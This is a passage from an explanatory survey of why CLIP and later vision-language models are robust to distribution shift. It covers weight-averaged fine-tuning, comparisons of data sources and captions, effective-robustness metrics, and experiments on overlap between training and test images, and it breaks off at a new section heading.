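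Andreassen and colleagues tracked how effective robustness changed during training. They took large networks that Google had pretrained on JFT, its collection of about 300 million labelled pictures, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and measured accuracy on the original and shifted test sets after every pass through the data. They did the same with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

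This explains why so few of the 204 models Taori and colleagues tested were above the line. Researchers normally released a pretrained model only after fine-tuning it on ImageNet, by which time it had lost most of its robustness. Andreassen and colleagues also classified ImageNet pictures with a JFT model that had not been fine-tuned, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its effective robustness equalled CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

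The robust models also made different mistakes. All the ordinary models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. The best JFT model, stopped at its peak, got 10% of those right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 pictures that only the JFT model had classified correctly and saw no pattern. The difficulty-and-skill explanation assumes that the same pictures are hard for every model. That assumption holds fairly well for ordinary ImageNet models but fails for the robust ones.

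Andreassen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning reduces effective robustness because the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it had without them. Keeping the old class list did not help either, and training on harder pictures preserved some robustness but lowered accuracy. In mid-2021, no known model had both high effective robustness and top accuracy.

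### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple remedy a few months later. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in the usual way, and then averaged the parameters of the original and the fine-tuned model one by one. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. A coefficient, α, sets the mix, from 0 for the zero-shot model to 1 for the fine-tuned one. "Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models" recommends 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value. The method needs no training beyond fine-tuning, and the averaged model is no slower than the original.

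| Version of CLIP | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| Average of zero-shot and all-layer versions | 86.8 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

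(The researchers ran the zero-shot model again in their own software, so its scores differ slightly from OpenAI's.)

Fine-tuning every layer did more damage than retraining only the last one, lowering accuracy on ImageNet-A by 12 points. The averaged model beat both the zero-shot model and the fully fine-tuned one on all six test sets. Its mean accuracy over the five shifted sets was 76.9%, compared with 73.4% for the zero-shot model and 68.6% for the fine-tuned one. But it kept only part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the zero-shot model is 5.8 points above the accuracy predicted by the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, the averaged model is 1.8 points above it, and the fine-tuned model is 0.1 points below it.

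The reason this works is easiest to see when only the last layer has changed, because averaging the parameters is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the zero-shot model gives a customer's phone picture of a mug 9 for "mug" and 4 for "bowl", while the fine-tuned model gives it 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, so the averaged model correctly chooses "mug". For a catalogue picture of a mug, the zero-shot model gives 6 and 7 and the fine-tuned model gives 10 and 3, so the averaged model chooses "mug" again, by 8 to 5. Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The zero-shot model had a larger gap between its top two scores on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned model had a larger gap on ImageNet. The two models also made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

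This argument does not carry over to a whole network, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks that started from different random parameters usually produces a network that is no better than guessing. Averaging can work when the two networks share part of their training. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for weighted averages all the way from the zero-shot parameters to the fine-tuned ones, but they left open why.

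Averaging also addresses the danger that fine-tuned models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely on the shifted sets. Two models fine-tuned identically except for the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on the shifted sets. A retailer who chose between such models by their accuracy on catalogue pictures could unknowingly pick the worse one for phone pictures.

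WiSE-FT also works beyond CLIP and ImageNet's variants. It raised the accuracy under distribution shift of BASIC, a larger Google model of the same kind, by more than 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. On six further shifts, including satellite images and video frames, it added between 1.7 and 23.2 points and never lowered accuracy on the original distribution by more than 0.3 points. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) confirmed the problem with ordinary fine-tuning, which raised a small CLIP model's accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9% on ImageNet but lowered its average on five shifted sets from 48.7% to 44.2%. The paper's own method beat WiSE-FT by about 2 points under shift on the largest CLIP model.

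Retraining only the last layer is not always the safer choice. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on pictures in different styles, such as photographs and quick drawings. Fully fine-tuned models averaged 73% on new styles, compared with 61% for models with only the last layer retrained. With CLIP on ImageNet, the order was reversed. One plausible reason is that CLIP could already recognise most of ImageNet's classes, so full fine-tuning had less room to improve the model and could damage more of its existing ability.

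### Digits, damaged pictures and pasted words

MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, is an easy test by modern standards. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% on it, while people get 99.75%. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, did better than CLIP. CLIP was good at reading digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, but its developers found almost no pictures resembling MNIST digits in the training data.

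"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, concludes that the model does little about the underlying problem of brittle generalization. It says CLIP instead tries to "circumvent" the problem by training on so much data that everything will be in-distribution, and calls this a naive assumption that MNIST easily violates. Marcus had made much the same argument with networks that could copy even numbers but not odd ones. Logistic regression beat CLIP on MNIST, though the comparison is a little unfair because logistic regression trained on MNIST's own labelled digits and CLIP saw none of them. Still, a model that can read printed text and has trained on 400 million pictures might be expected to recognise a handwritten 4. CLIP was also only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car in a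 photograph.

CLIP's robustness did not extend to artificially altered pictures either. Wang and colleagues tested six CLIP models on several kinds of adversarial attack and on three synthetic shifts, including blurred or noisy pictures and pictures repainted in artistic styles. Across these tests, CLIP scored 11.8% lower on average than ordinary ImageNet models of the same design.

That figure overstates CLIP's weakness, because its accuracy on the undamaged pictures was also lower. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was about as robust as the ordinary models relative to its ImageNet accuracy, so training on 400 million pictures had brought no gain in effective robustness. CLIP did lose more accuracy under some attacks, though. In one attack that relied only on submitting pictures and observing the answers, the ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% and the CLIP version 42.8%, about 9 and 24 points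 below their respective scores on the full ImageNet test set.

CLIP's training on text also created a new weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet picture and in four places on each CIFAR-10 picture. An ImageNet picture of a bald eagle, for example, might carry the word "boathouse". CLIP's performance dropped by 34.7% on average, and it was far more vulnerable than the ordinary models. This is a natural mistake given CLIP's training, because words in a web picture often match the text beside it.

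### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021, companies have trained models of the same type on billions of pictures. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented Meta's version, which was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. The paper compared it with Google's CoCa and SigLIP 2, among others. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested smaller versions of Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 alongside a new model, which was trained to imitate three existing models using fewer than 100 million pictures. All the scores below are zero-shot except those of the ResNet and the fitted CLIP model.

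| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 2.7 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| CLIP, last layer fitted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| CoCa | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
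| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| *2026 tests:* | | | | | | |
| Perception Encoder, smaller | 83.6 | 77.9 | – | 90.2 | 95.3 | 73.5 |
| SigLIP 2, smaller | 83.8 | 77.8 | – | 85.6 | 95.8 | 76.0 |
| IronViT | 83.3 | 76.9 | – | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 |

The largest Perception Encoder matches the 85.4% ImageNet accuracy that CLIP reached after fitting, but without training on ImageNet's labels. It scores 22 points higher than the fitted CLIP on ObjectNet and 19 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. The conflict between ImageNet accuracy and robustness that Andreassen and colleagues described therefore resulted from fine-tuning and does not hold generally.

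The size of the remaining gap depends on the test set. Subtracting Perception Encoder's scores on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R from its 85.4% on ImageNet would be misleading, because those test sets cover only 113 or 200 of ImageNet's classes, which makes them easier in one respect. But its 92.6% on ImageNet-A is above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, and its 96.5% on ImageNet-R leaves little room for a gap. On ObjectNet it scores 88.2%, while people named about 95% of the objects in an easier version of the task. Its accuracy drops to 79.0% when it has to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes.

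ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, so their scores can be compared directly with ImageNet's. Perception Encoder loses 8.9 points on sketches and 5.2 on ImageNetV2, where CLIP lost 6.1. Most of that small improvement on ImageNetV2 comes from higher accuracy overall. On the logit scale, CLIP was 0.27 above the line for ImageNet models, and Perception Encoder is 0.26 above it. Four years of work and more than ten times as many images have raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but have not moved the models further above that line. Part of the remaining loss on ImageNetV2 is probably due to the test itself, which has somewhat harder images and more wrong labels than the original.

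Bolya and colleagues also improved accuracy without more data or compute, by changing the training procedure step by step on a fixed set of 2.3 billion images. Larger batches added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on the average of the six test sets in the table, and a higher image resolution at the end of training added 0.5 and 1.4. Randomly cropping, mirroring and changing the brightness of images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. They took this as a sign that better training techniques can improve robustness in particular. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gain of one point on ImageNet normally comes with a gain of several points on a test like ImageNet-A, even for models on the line.

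Among the models in the 2026 comparison, ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on ImageNet-A. IronViT and the smaller Perception Encoder are only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but 8 points apart on ImageNet-A, even though one of the three models that IronViT imitated was the largest Perception Encoder. Huang and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a strong model that learns from pictures without text and has no zero-shot score because it cannot relate pictures to class names. With a last layer trained on ImageNet, it scored 87.1%, about the same as the other models tested that way.

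The newest general-purpose models still lose accuracy on shifted versions of harder visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, paper folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. The models attempted the puzzles zero-shot, without training on the benchmark's examples, so they may have scored lower on the out-of-distribution puzzles simply because those puzzles are harder.

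## Which ingredient made CLIP robust: data, language or training method

CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once, so we can't tell from its scores alone which difference produced its effective robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the source of those images, the text used in training, the text used to name the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each picture to its own text. They concluded that the source of the images explains almost all of the gain. Later studies mostly support this, but they raise the question of whether CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures better or was simply trained on more kinds of picture.

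Dataset size was the easiest cause to rule out. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already found that training on a random fraction of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves models on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Those experiments used collections no larger than ImageNet. For larger collections, *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites models from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. The OpenCLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same line as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

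### The same pictures with captions and with labels

Testing the effect of text requires pictures with both a class label and a caption that somebody wrote for their own purposes. ImageNet's training images came with labels only, but many were from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of the 1.2 million images, creating ImageNet-Captions. One picture labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text includes the class name for 94% of the pictures.

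Researchers trained a CLIP model on pictures with captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures with labels. They also trained classifiers on random fractions of the labelled pictures.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
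| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Captions of the form "A photo of a payphone" | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

Training on the original captions gave much lower accuracy than training on labels, so the fair comparison is with the label-trained classifiers that used only 30% and 40% of the pictures. Interpolating between those two suggests that a label-trained model with the same 31.5% ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained model would get about 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption-trained model scored about a point lower on the first three and two points higher on ObjectNet. By comparison, OpenAI's CLIP beat a ResNet of equal ImageNet accuracy by 35 to 51 points on ObjectNet,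 sketches and renditions.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. They kept this network fixed while training the image network. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

In the last row of the table, contrastive training used a stock phrase in place of each caption and reached slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary training on labels. This suggests that the low accuracy in the first row came mostly from irrelevant words in the captions, not from the loss. But the contrastive model was no more robust than the ordinary one, scoring 4 points lower on renditions and 3 points lower on sketches. Fang and colleagues also tested SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn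 by comparing images without any text. Models trained on ImageNet with these methods had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation is the text used at test time. In more than a hundred tests of one trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues changed the class names, removed the phrase around them or surrounded them with random words. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

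### The same web photographs without a language model

The opposite experiment kept the varied web pictures and removed most of the language. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on these photographs without their text, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained exactly one, and trained the network on them for one pass, using the class names as labels.

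The model whose labels came from a simple word search of captions reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two have similar effective robustness. The first model still relied on text for its labels, but it didn't use a language model. On this evidence, captions matter mainly because they let researchers train on a wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

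Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Data or Language Supervision*, using 10 million captioned web pictures. They trained CLIP on the pictures and captions, and DINO, a method that learns without text, on the pictures alone. With a final layer fitted to labelled images, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Language did help with some fine distinctions, such as car models (74.7% for CLIP, 54.1% for DINO), and with reading text in pictures.

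The paper presents the similar ImageNetV2 scores as agreement with Fang and colleagues, but the scores are weak evidence of that. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 52.9% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2 for models with these ImageNet accuracies, so neither model had any effective robustness to explain. Fitting the last layer to ImageNet's labels may have removed any they had, as it did for OpenAI's CLIP.

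### What differs inside a robust model

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for traces of robustness in the vector that a network computes from each picture. They compared 39 models, including robust CLIP models, versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. In many of the robust models, a few of the numbers in each vector were far larger than the rest. The researchers measured this with the kurtosis, the average over all the numbers hᵢ in the vector of

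((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ is the mean of the numbers and σ their standard deviation. Numbers that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one of 512 such numbers is replaced by a value 20 times the usual spread, the kurtosis rises to about 100.

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models had a kurtosis close to 3. Crabbé and colleagues propose unusually large values as a sign of robustness that can be checked without shifted test images. A model can still be robust without them, though. Some robust models lacked them, and so did the fine-tuned models, most of which had kept part of their effective robustness. The researchers suspect that large, varied training data produces both the extreme values and the robustness, but they did not test this.

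They also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "flower", "metal" or "swirly", they could detect in each network's vectors. Robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than ordinary classifiers did, but so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, which were not robust. Training on text thus seems to help a network represent more concepts without making it more robust, as we would expect from Fang and colleagues' experiments.

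### Mixing web sources

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" source of images. Their experiments show that ImageNet and YFCC have different effects on robustness, but they did not measure diversity or vary it separately. If diversity were the cause, combining several web sources should give a more robust model than any one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on each of six collections of 5 to 15.5 million captioned pictures, taken from Flickr (YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two broad selections of web pages, one of them called LAION. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. But Shutterstock did best on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, while LAION, Shutterstock and the other selection of web pages did best on renditions. This makes sense if a source's content matters more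 than its general quality, since Shutterstock sells many drawings and Reddit users post many everyday photographs.

Combining data sources did not make models more robust than the best single source. Models trained on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the YFCC and LAION lines. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line as using 15 million. As the share of LAION pictures grew, the line moved smoothly from the YFCC line to the LAION line. A mixture of all six sources was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift.

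A simple mathematical model shows why. As in Miller and colleagues' theorem, there are two classes and a linear classifier, but now the classifier's direction depends on the training data. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training source, and let θ_ID and θ_OOD be the corresponding directions for the two test sets. If ρ measures how clearly the classes separate in each test set, the line on probit axes has the slope

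slope = ρ_OOD cos(θ_OOD, θ) / (ρ_ID cos(θ_ID, θ))

The formula depends on the source of the training images but not on their number. Mixing two sources replaces θ with the average of their directions, weighted by each source's share of the images.

Suppose both test sets have the same ρ, the photographs have the direction (1, 0) and the sketches have the direction (0.6, 0.8). A source of pure photographs, with direction (1, 0), gives a slope of 0.6. A source with some drawings, with direction (1, 0.3), gives 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.84. An equal mixture of the two has the direction (1, 0.15) and a slope of only 0.72, because the pure photographs dilute the drawings. Models with 80% accuracy on photographs would then have 69%, 76% and 73% accuracy on sketches, respectively.

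Dilution is a smaller problem than it sounds. A larger mixture usually raises in-distribution accuracy, so the model may still classify more sketches correctly even if its effective robustness is lower. A mixture can also be second best on every test and still be the best choice for someone who does not know which shift to expect. However, the experiments show that adding sources does not automatically make a model more robust.

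Filtering pictures may work better. LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each web picture matched its text, and discarded poor matches. In the mathematical model, using a more robust classifier to filter a source always improves the slope. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether filtering explains LAION's robustness. Such a test would require training on the unfiltered web pages.

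### Variety and quantity

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that the quantity of pretraining data mattered more than its variety. The researchers pretrained networks on different subsets of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 camera-trap images and tested them on images from cameras at new locations. With the total fixed at 60,000 or 300,000 pretraining images, using many classes worked no better or worse than using fewer classes with more images each. Varying the number of subclasses, such as dog breeds, within each class also had no effect. Pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals. But networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as those without pretraining, those pretrained on 25,000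 were clearly more robust, and those pretrained on the full collections were more robust still.

This is consistent with the finding that more data of the same kind leaves the line unchanged, because Ramanujan and colleagues added pictures from other sources, not more camera-trap pictures. They varied the subjects of the photographs but not the style, so their results do not show whether adding drawings to a set of photographs would help with sketches.

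*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training CLIP on more styles of picture improved its accuracy on sketches and clip art. The effect was smaller when the main training collection was larger and already contained some non-photographic images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated variety from quantity more strictly, using artificial pictures that combine two properties, such as a colour and a shape. Training on more pictures of the same combinations did not help networks handle new combinations, but training on a wider range of colours, shapes and combinations did. Variety therefore seems to help when it involves the property that changes at test time.

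### A plane instead of a line

All these measurements of effective robustness on ImageNet's variants use ImageNet as the ID test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that this overstates the robustness of models trained on other data. A model trained on web pictures is at a disadvantage on ImageNet's own test, and its low score there makes any given OOD score look more impressive.

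Whether CLIP models trained on YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet models depended on which in-distribution (ID) test was used to predict their accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models did better than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, and the ImageNet models did worse. The order was mostly reversed when the expectation was based on a second ID test, made from YFCC pictures held out of training and labeled from the photographers' tags.

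Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID tests together. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test, the predicted accuracy β satisfies

logit(β) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

With two ID accuracies instead of one, the line becomes a plane. Shi and colleagues fit its weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. They measure effective robustness relative to this plane.

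Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ImageNet model scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on the web test, a web model scores 60% and 80%, and both score 60% on a shifted test. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, the ImageNet model loses 20 points and the web model loses none, so the web model looks more robust. Measured against web accuracy alone, the reverse is true. If both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.5, the plane uses both accuracies, whose logits are 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. For each model it predicts a logit of 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0.41 − 0.5 = 0.40, or 60%. Both models score exactly that, so neither has any effective robustness. If the web model scored 70% on the shifted test instead, it would have 10 points of effective robustness.

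In the actual data, the differences nearly disappeared. The table gives average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

| Comparison | Models | With the line (points) | With the plane (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
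| | trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have negative values in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted each line to all the models in the comparison. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained only 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two in-distribution accuracies together explained 98%.

Some models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit the plane still scored above it. A larger CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pictures was 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, though slightly below it on sketches and ObjectNet. Models made by averaging the weights of a LAION-trained CLIP and its fine-tuned version were 10 points above the plane on sketches. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about these averaged models because it is unclear what counts as their training source. They could not apply the method to OpenAI's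 own CLIP because its training data is private.

### Robust, or familiar with more kinds of picture

Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. A web-trained model still recognises many more sketches than an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy, but their conclusion challenges the explanation that it has a general ability to handle unfamiliar sources better than its accuracy on web pictures would predict.

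The plane's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, even against that explanation. As the amount of training data grows, ImageNet models trace one line through the three-dimensional plot and web models trace another. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model of linear classifiers, both lines pass through the point for random guessing, and two lines that meet lie in a common plane. Models trained on mixtures lie in it too, because their directions are averages of the two sources' directions. The plane would therefore fit, and effective robustness would be zero, whatever the models had learned from the web pictures. The result would be much the same for real networks if they behaved roughly like these linear classifiers.

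The choice of the second in-distribution test also matters. If the LAION test includes drawings and toys, accuracy on it partly measures the skill that ImageNet-R is supposed to test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted sets may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. In that case, their result suggests that the robustness comes from the broader coverage of web data, which doesn't refute the robustness claim.

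Images that are rare on the web are a better test of the two explanations. CLIP's poor score on handwritten digits and its results on camera-trap images both favour coverage. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models, including OpenAI's, on camera-trap images, the results fell on the same line as those of networks pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning may have erased an initial advantage of CLIP, but it did not erase the advantage of ImageNet pretraining over no pretraining.

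## Were the test images already in the web data?

ImageNet excludes drawings, but the web has many of them. Sketches may therefore not be out-of-distribution (OOD) for CLIP, and its 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch over a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy may not reflect any ability to handle unfamiliar images.

The training data could overlap with the test images in three ways. It may contain copies of them, or close neighbours such as another sketch of the same kind of teapot. It may also contain pictures in the same style, such as sketches of many things, whether or not they include teapots. Copies matter very little and close neighbours somewhat more, but much of CLIP's success on drawings and other renditions depends on having trained on pictures in those styles.

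### Copies

CLIP's developers searched their own training data for copies of the pictures in 35 test sets. They ran a program that detects near-duplicates, checked its matches by eye to choose a cut-off for each test set, and compared CLIP's accuracy on pictures with and without a copy. If a share *a* of the test pictures have copies, and the model's accuracy is O on those and C on the rest, the copies raise its overall score by

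a × O + (1 − a) × C − C = a × (O − C)

In the median test set, 2.2% of the images had copies in CLIP's training data, and these copies rarely changed the overall score by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs where 12.1% had copies. On a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, 21.5% had copies, but the gain was only 0.2 points because the captions of those copies often did not mention the place. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures are newer than CLIP's training data.

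The detector may have missed some copies among 400 million pictures. The comparison can also be misleading, because pictures with copies may be easier or harder for other reasons. In one video test, many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes. But the formula limits the effect of copies, since *a* × (O − C) can never be larger than *a*.

Because OpenAI's data is private, outside researchers use LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, 1.0% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. Copies could therefore add at most 3.1 points to a LAION-trained model's score on sketches, far less than CLIP's 35-point lead. ImageNet's own training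 set also contains near-copies of 2.7% of its validation pictures.

### Close neighbours

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar two pictures were by the cosine between their CLIP vectors, which is high when the pictures share both content and style. For 98% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, the most similar training picture was in LAION rather than ImageNet. The share was 88% for ImageNet-R, 63% for ObjectNet and 39% for ImageNetV2.

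Similarity also went with accuracy. A LAION-trained CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% when it was nearly identical. This does not prove that the neighbours helped, because a clear drawing of a common object is easy to recognise and also likely to have look-alikes online. The researchers therefore removed the neighbours and trained CLIP again:

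1. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity.
2. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that.
3. They added ImageNet's training pictures to the rest, so that the nearest training picture was exactly as close as it is for an ImageNet model.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the result.

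Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a teapot is a photograph of a white teapot, with a similarity of 0.60. A LAION copy of the sketch at 0.97 and a different teapot sketch at 0.75 are both deleted because they exceed 0.60. A sketch of a bicycle at 0.40 stays.

The researchers started with a version of LAION containing 200 million images, from which they had already removed near-duplicates. All the models used ViT-B/32, a small CLIP design.

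| Pruned to match ImageNet's distance from | Pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
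| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 22.7 | 72.8 | 50.1 |
| All six sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on renditions by 3.4 points. An ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 14% on sketches, so the pruned CLIP was still about 30 points ahead. Close neighbours explain only about 15% of CLIP's original lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better.

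The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The pruning equalises the distance to the nearest picture, but not the number of pictures slightly further away. After pruning for sketches, ImageNet had 131,000 pictures with at least 90% of the similarity that triggered deletion, while LAION still had 8.9 million, many of which could be sketches.

Larger cuts lowered accuracy more. When the researchers removed the 50 to 150 million pictures most similar to the test sketches, accuracy on sketches fell much faster than when they removed as many at random. But when they discarded the half of the collection least similar to the six test sets, a CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million pictures averaged 50.7% on those sets, the same as one trained on all 200 million. Removing the pictures most similar to the test sets sometimes raised accuracy on handwritten digits, so those pictures were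 not simply better training material.

### Whole styles

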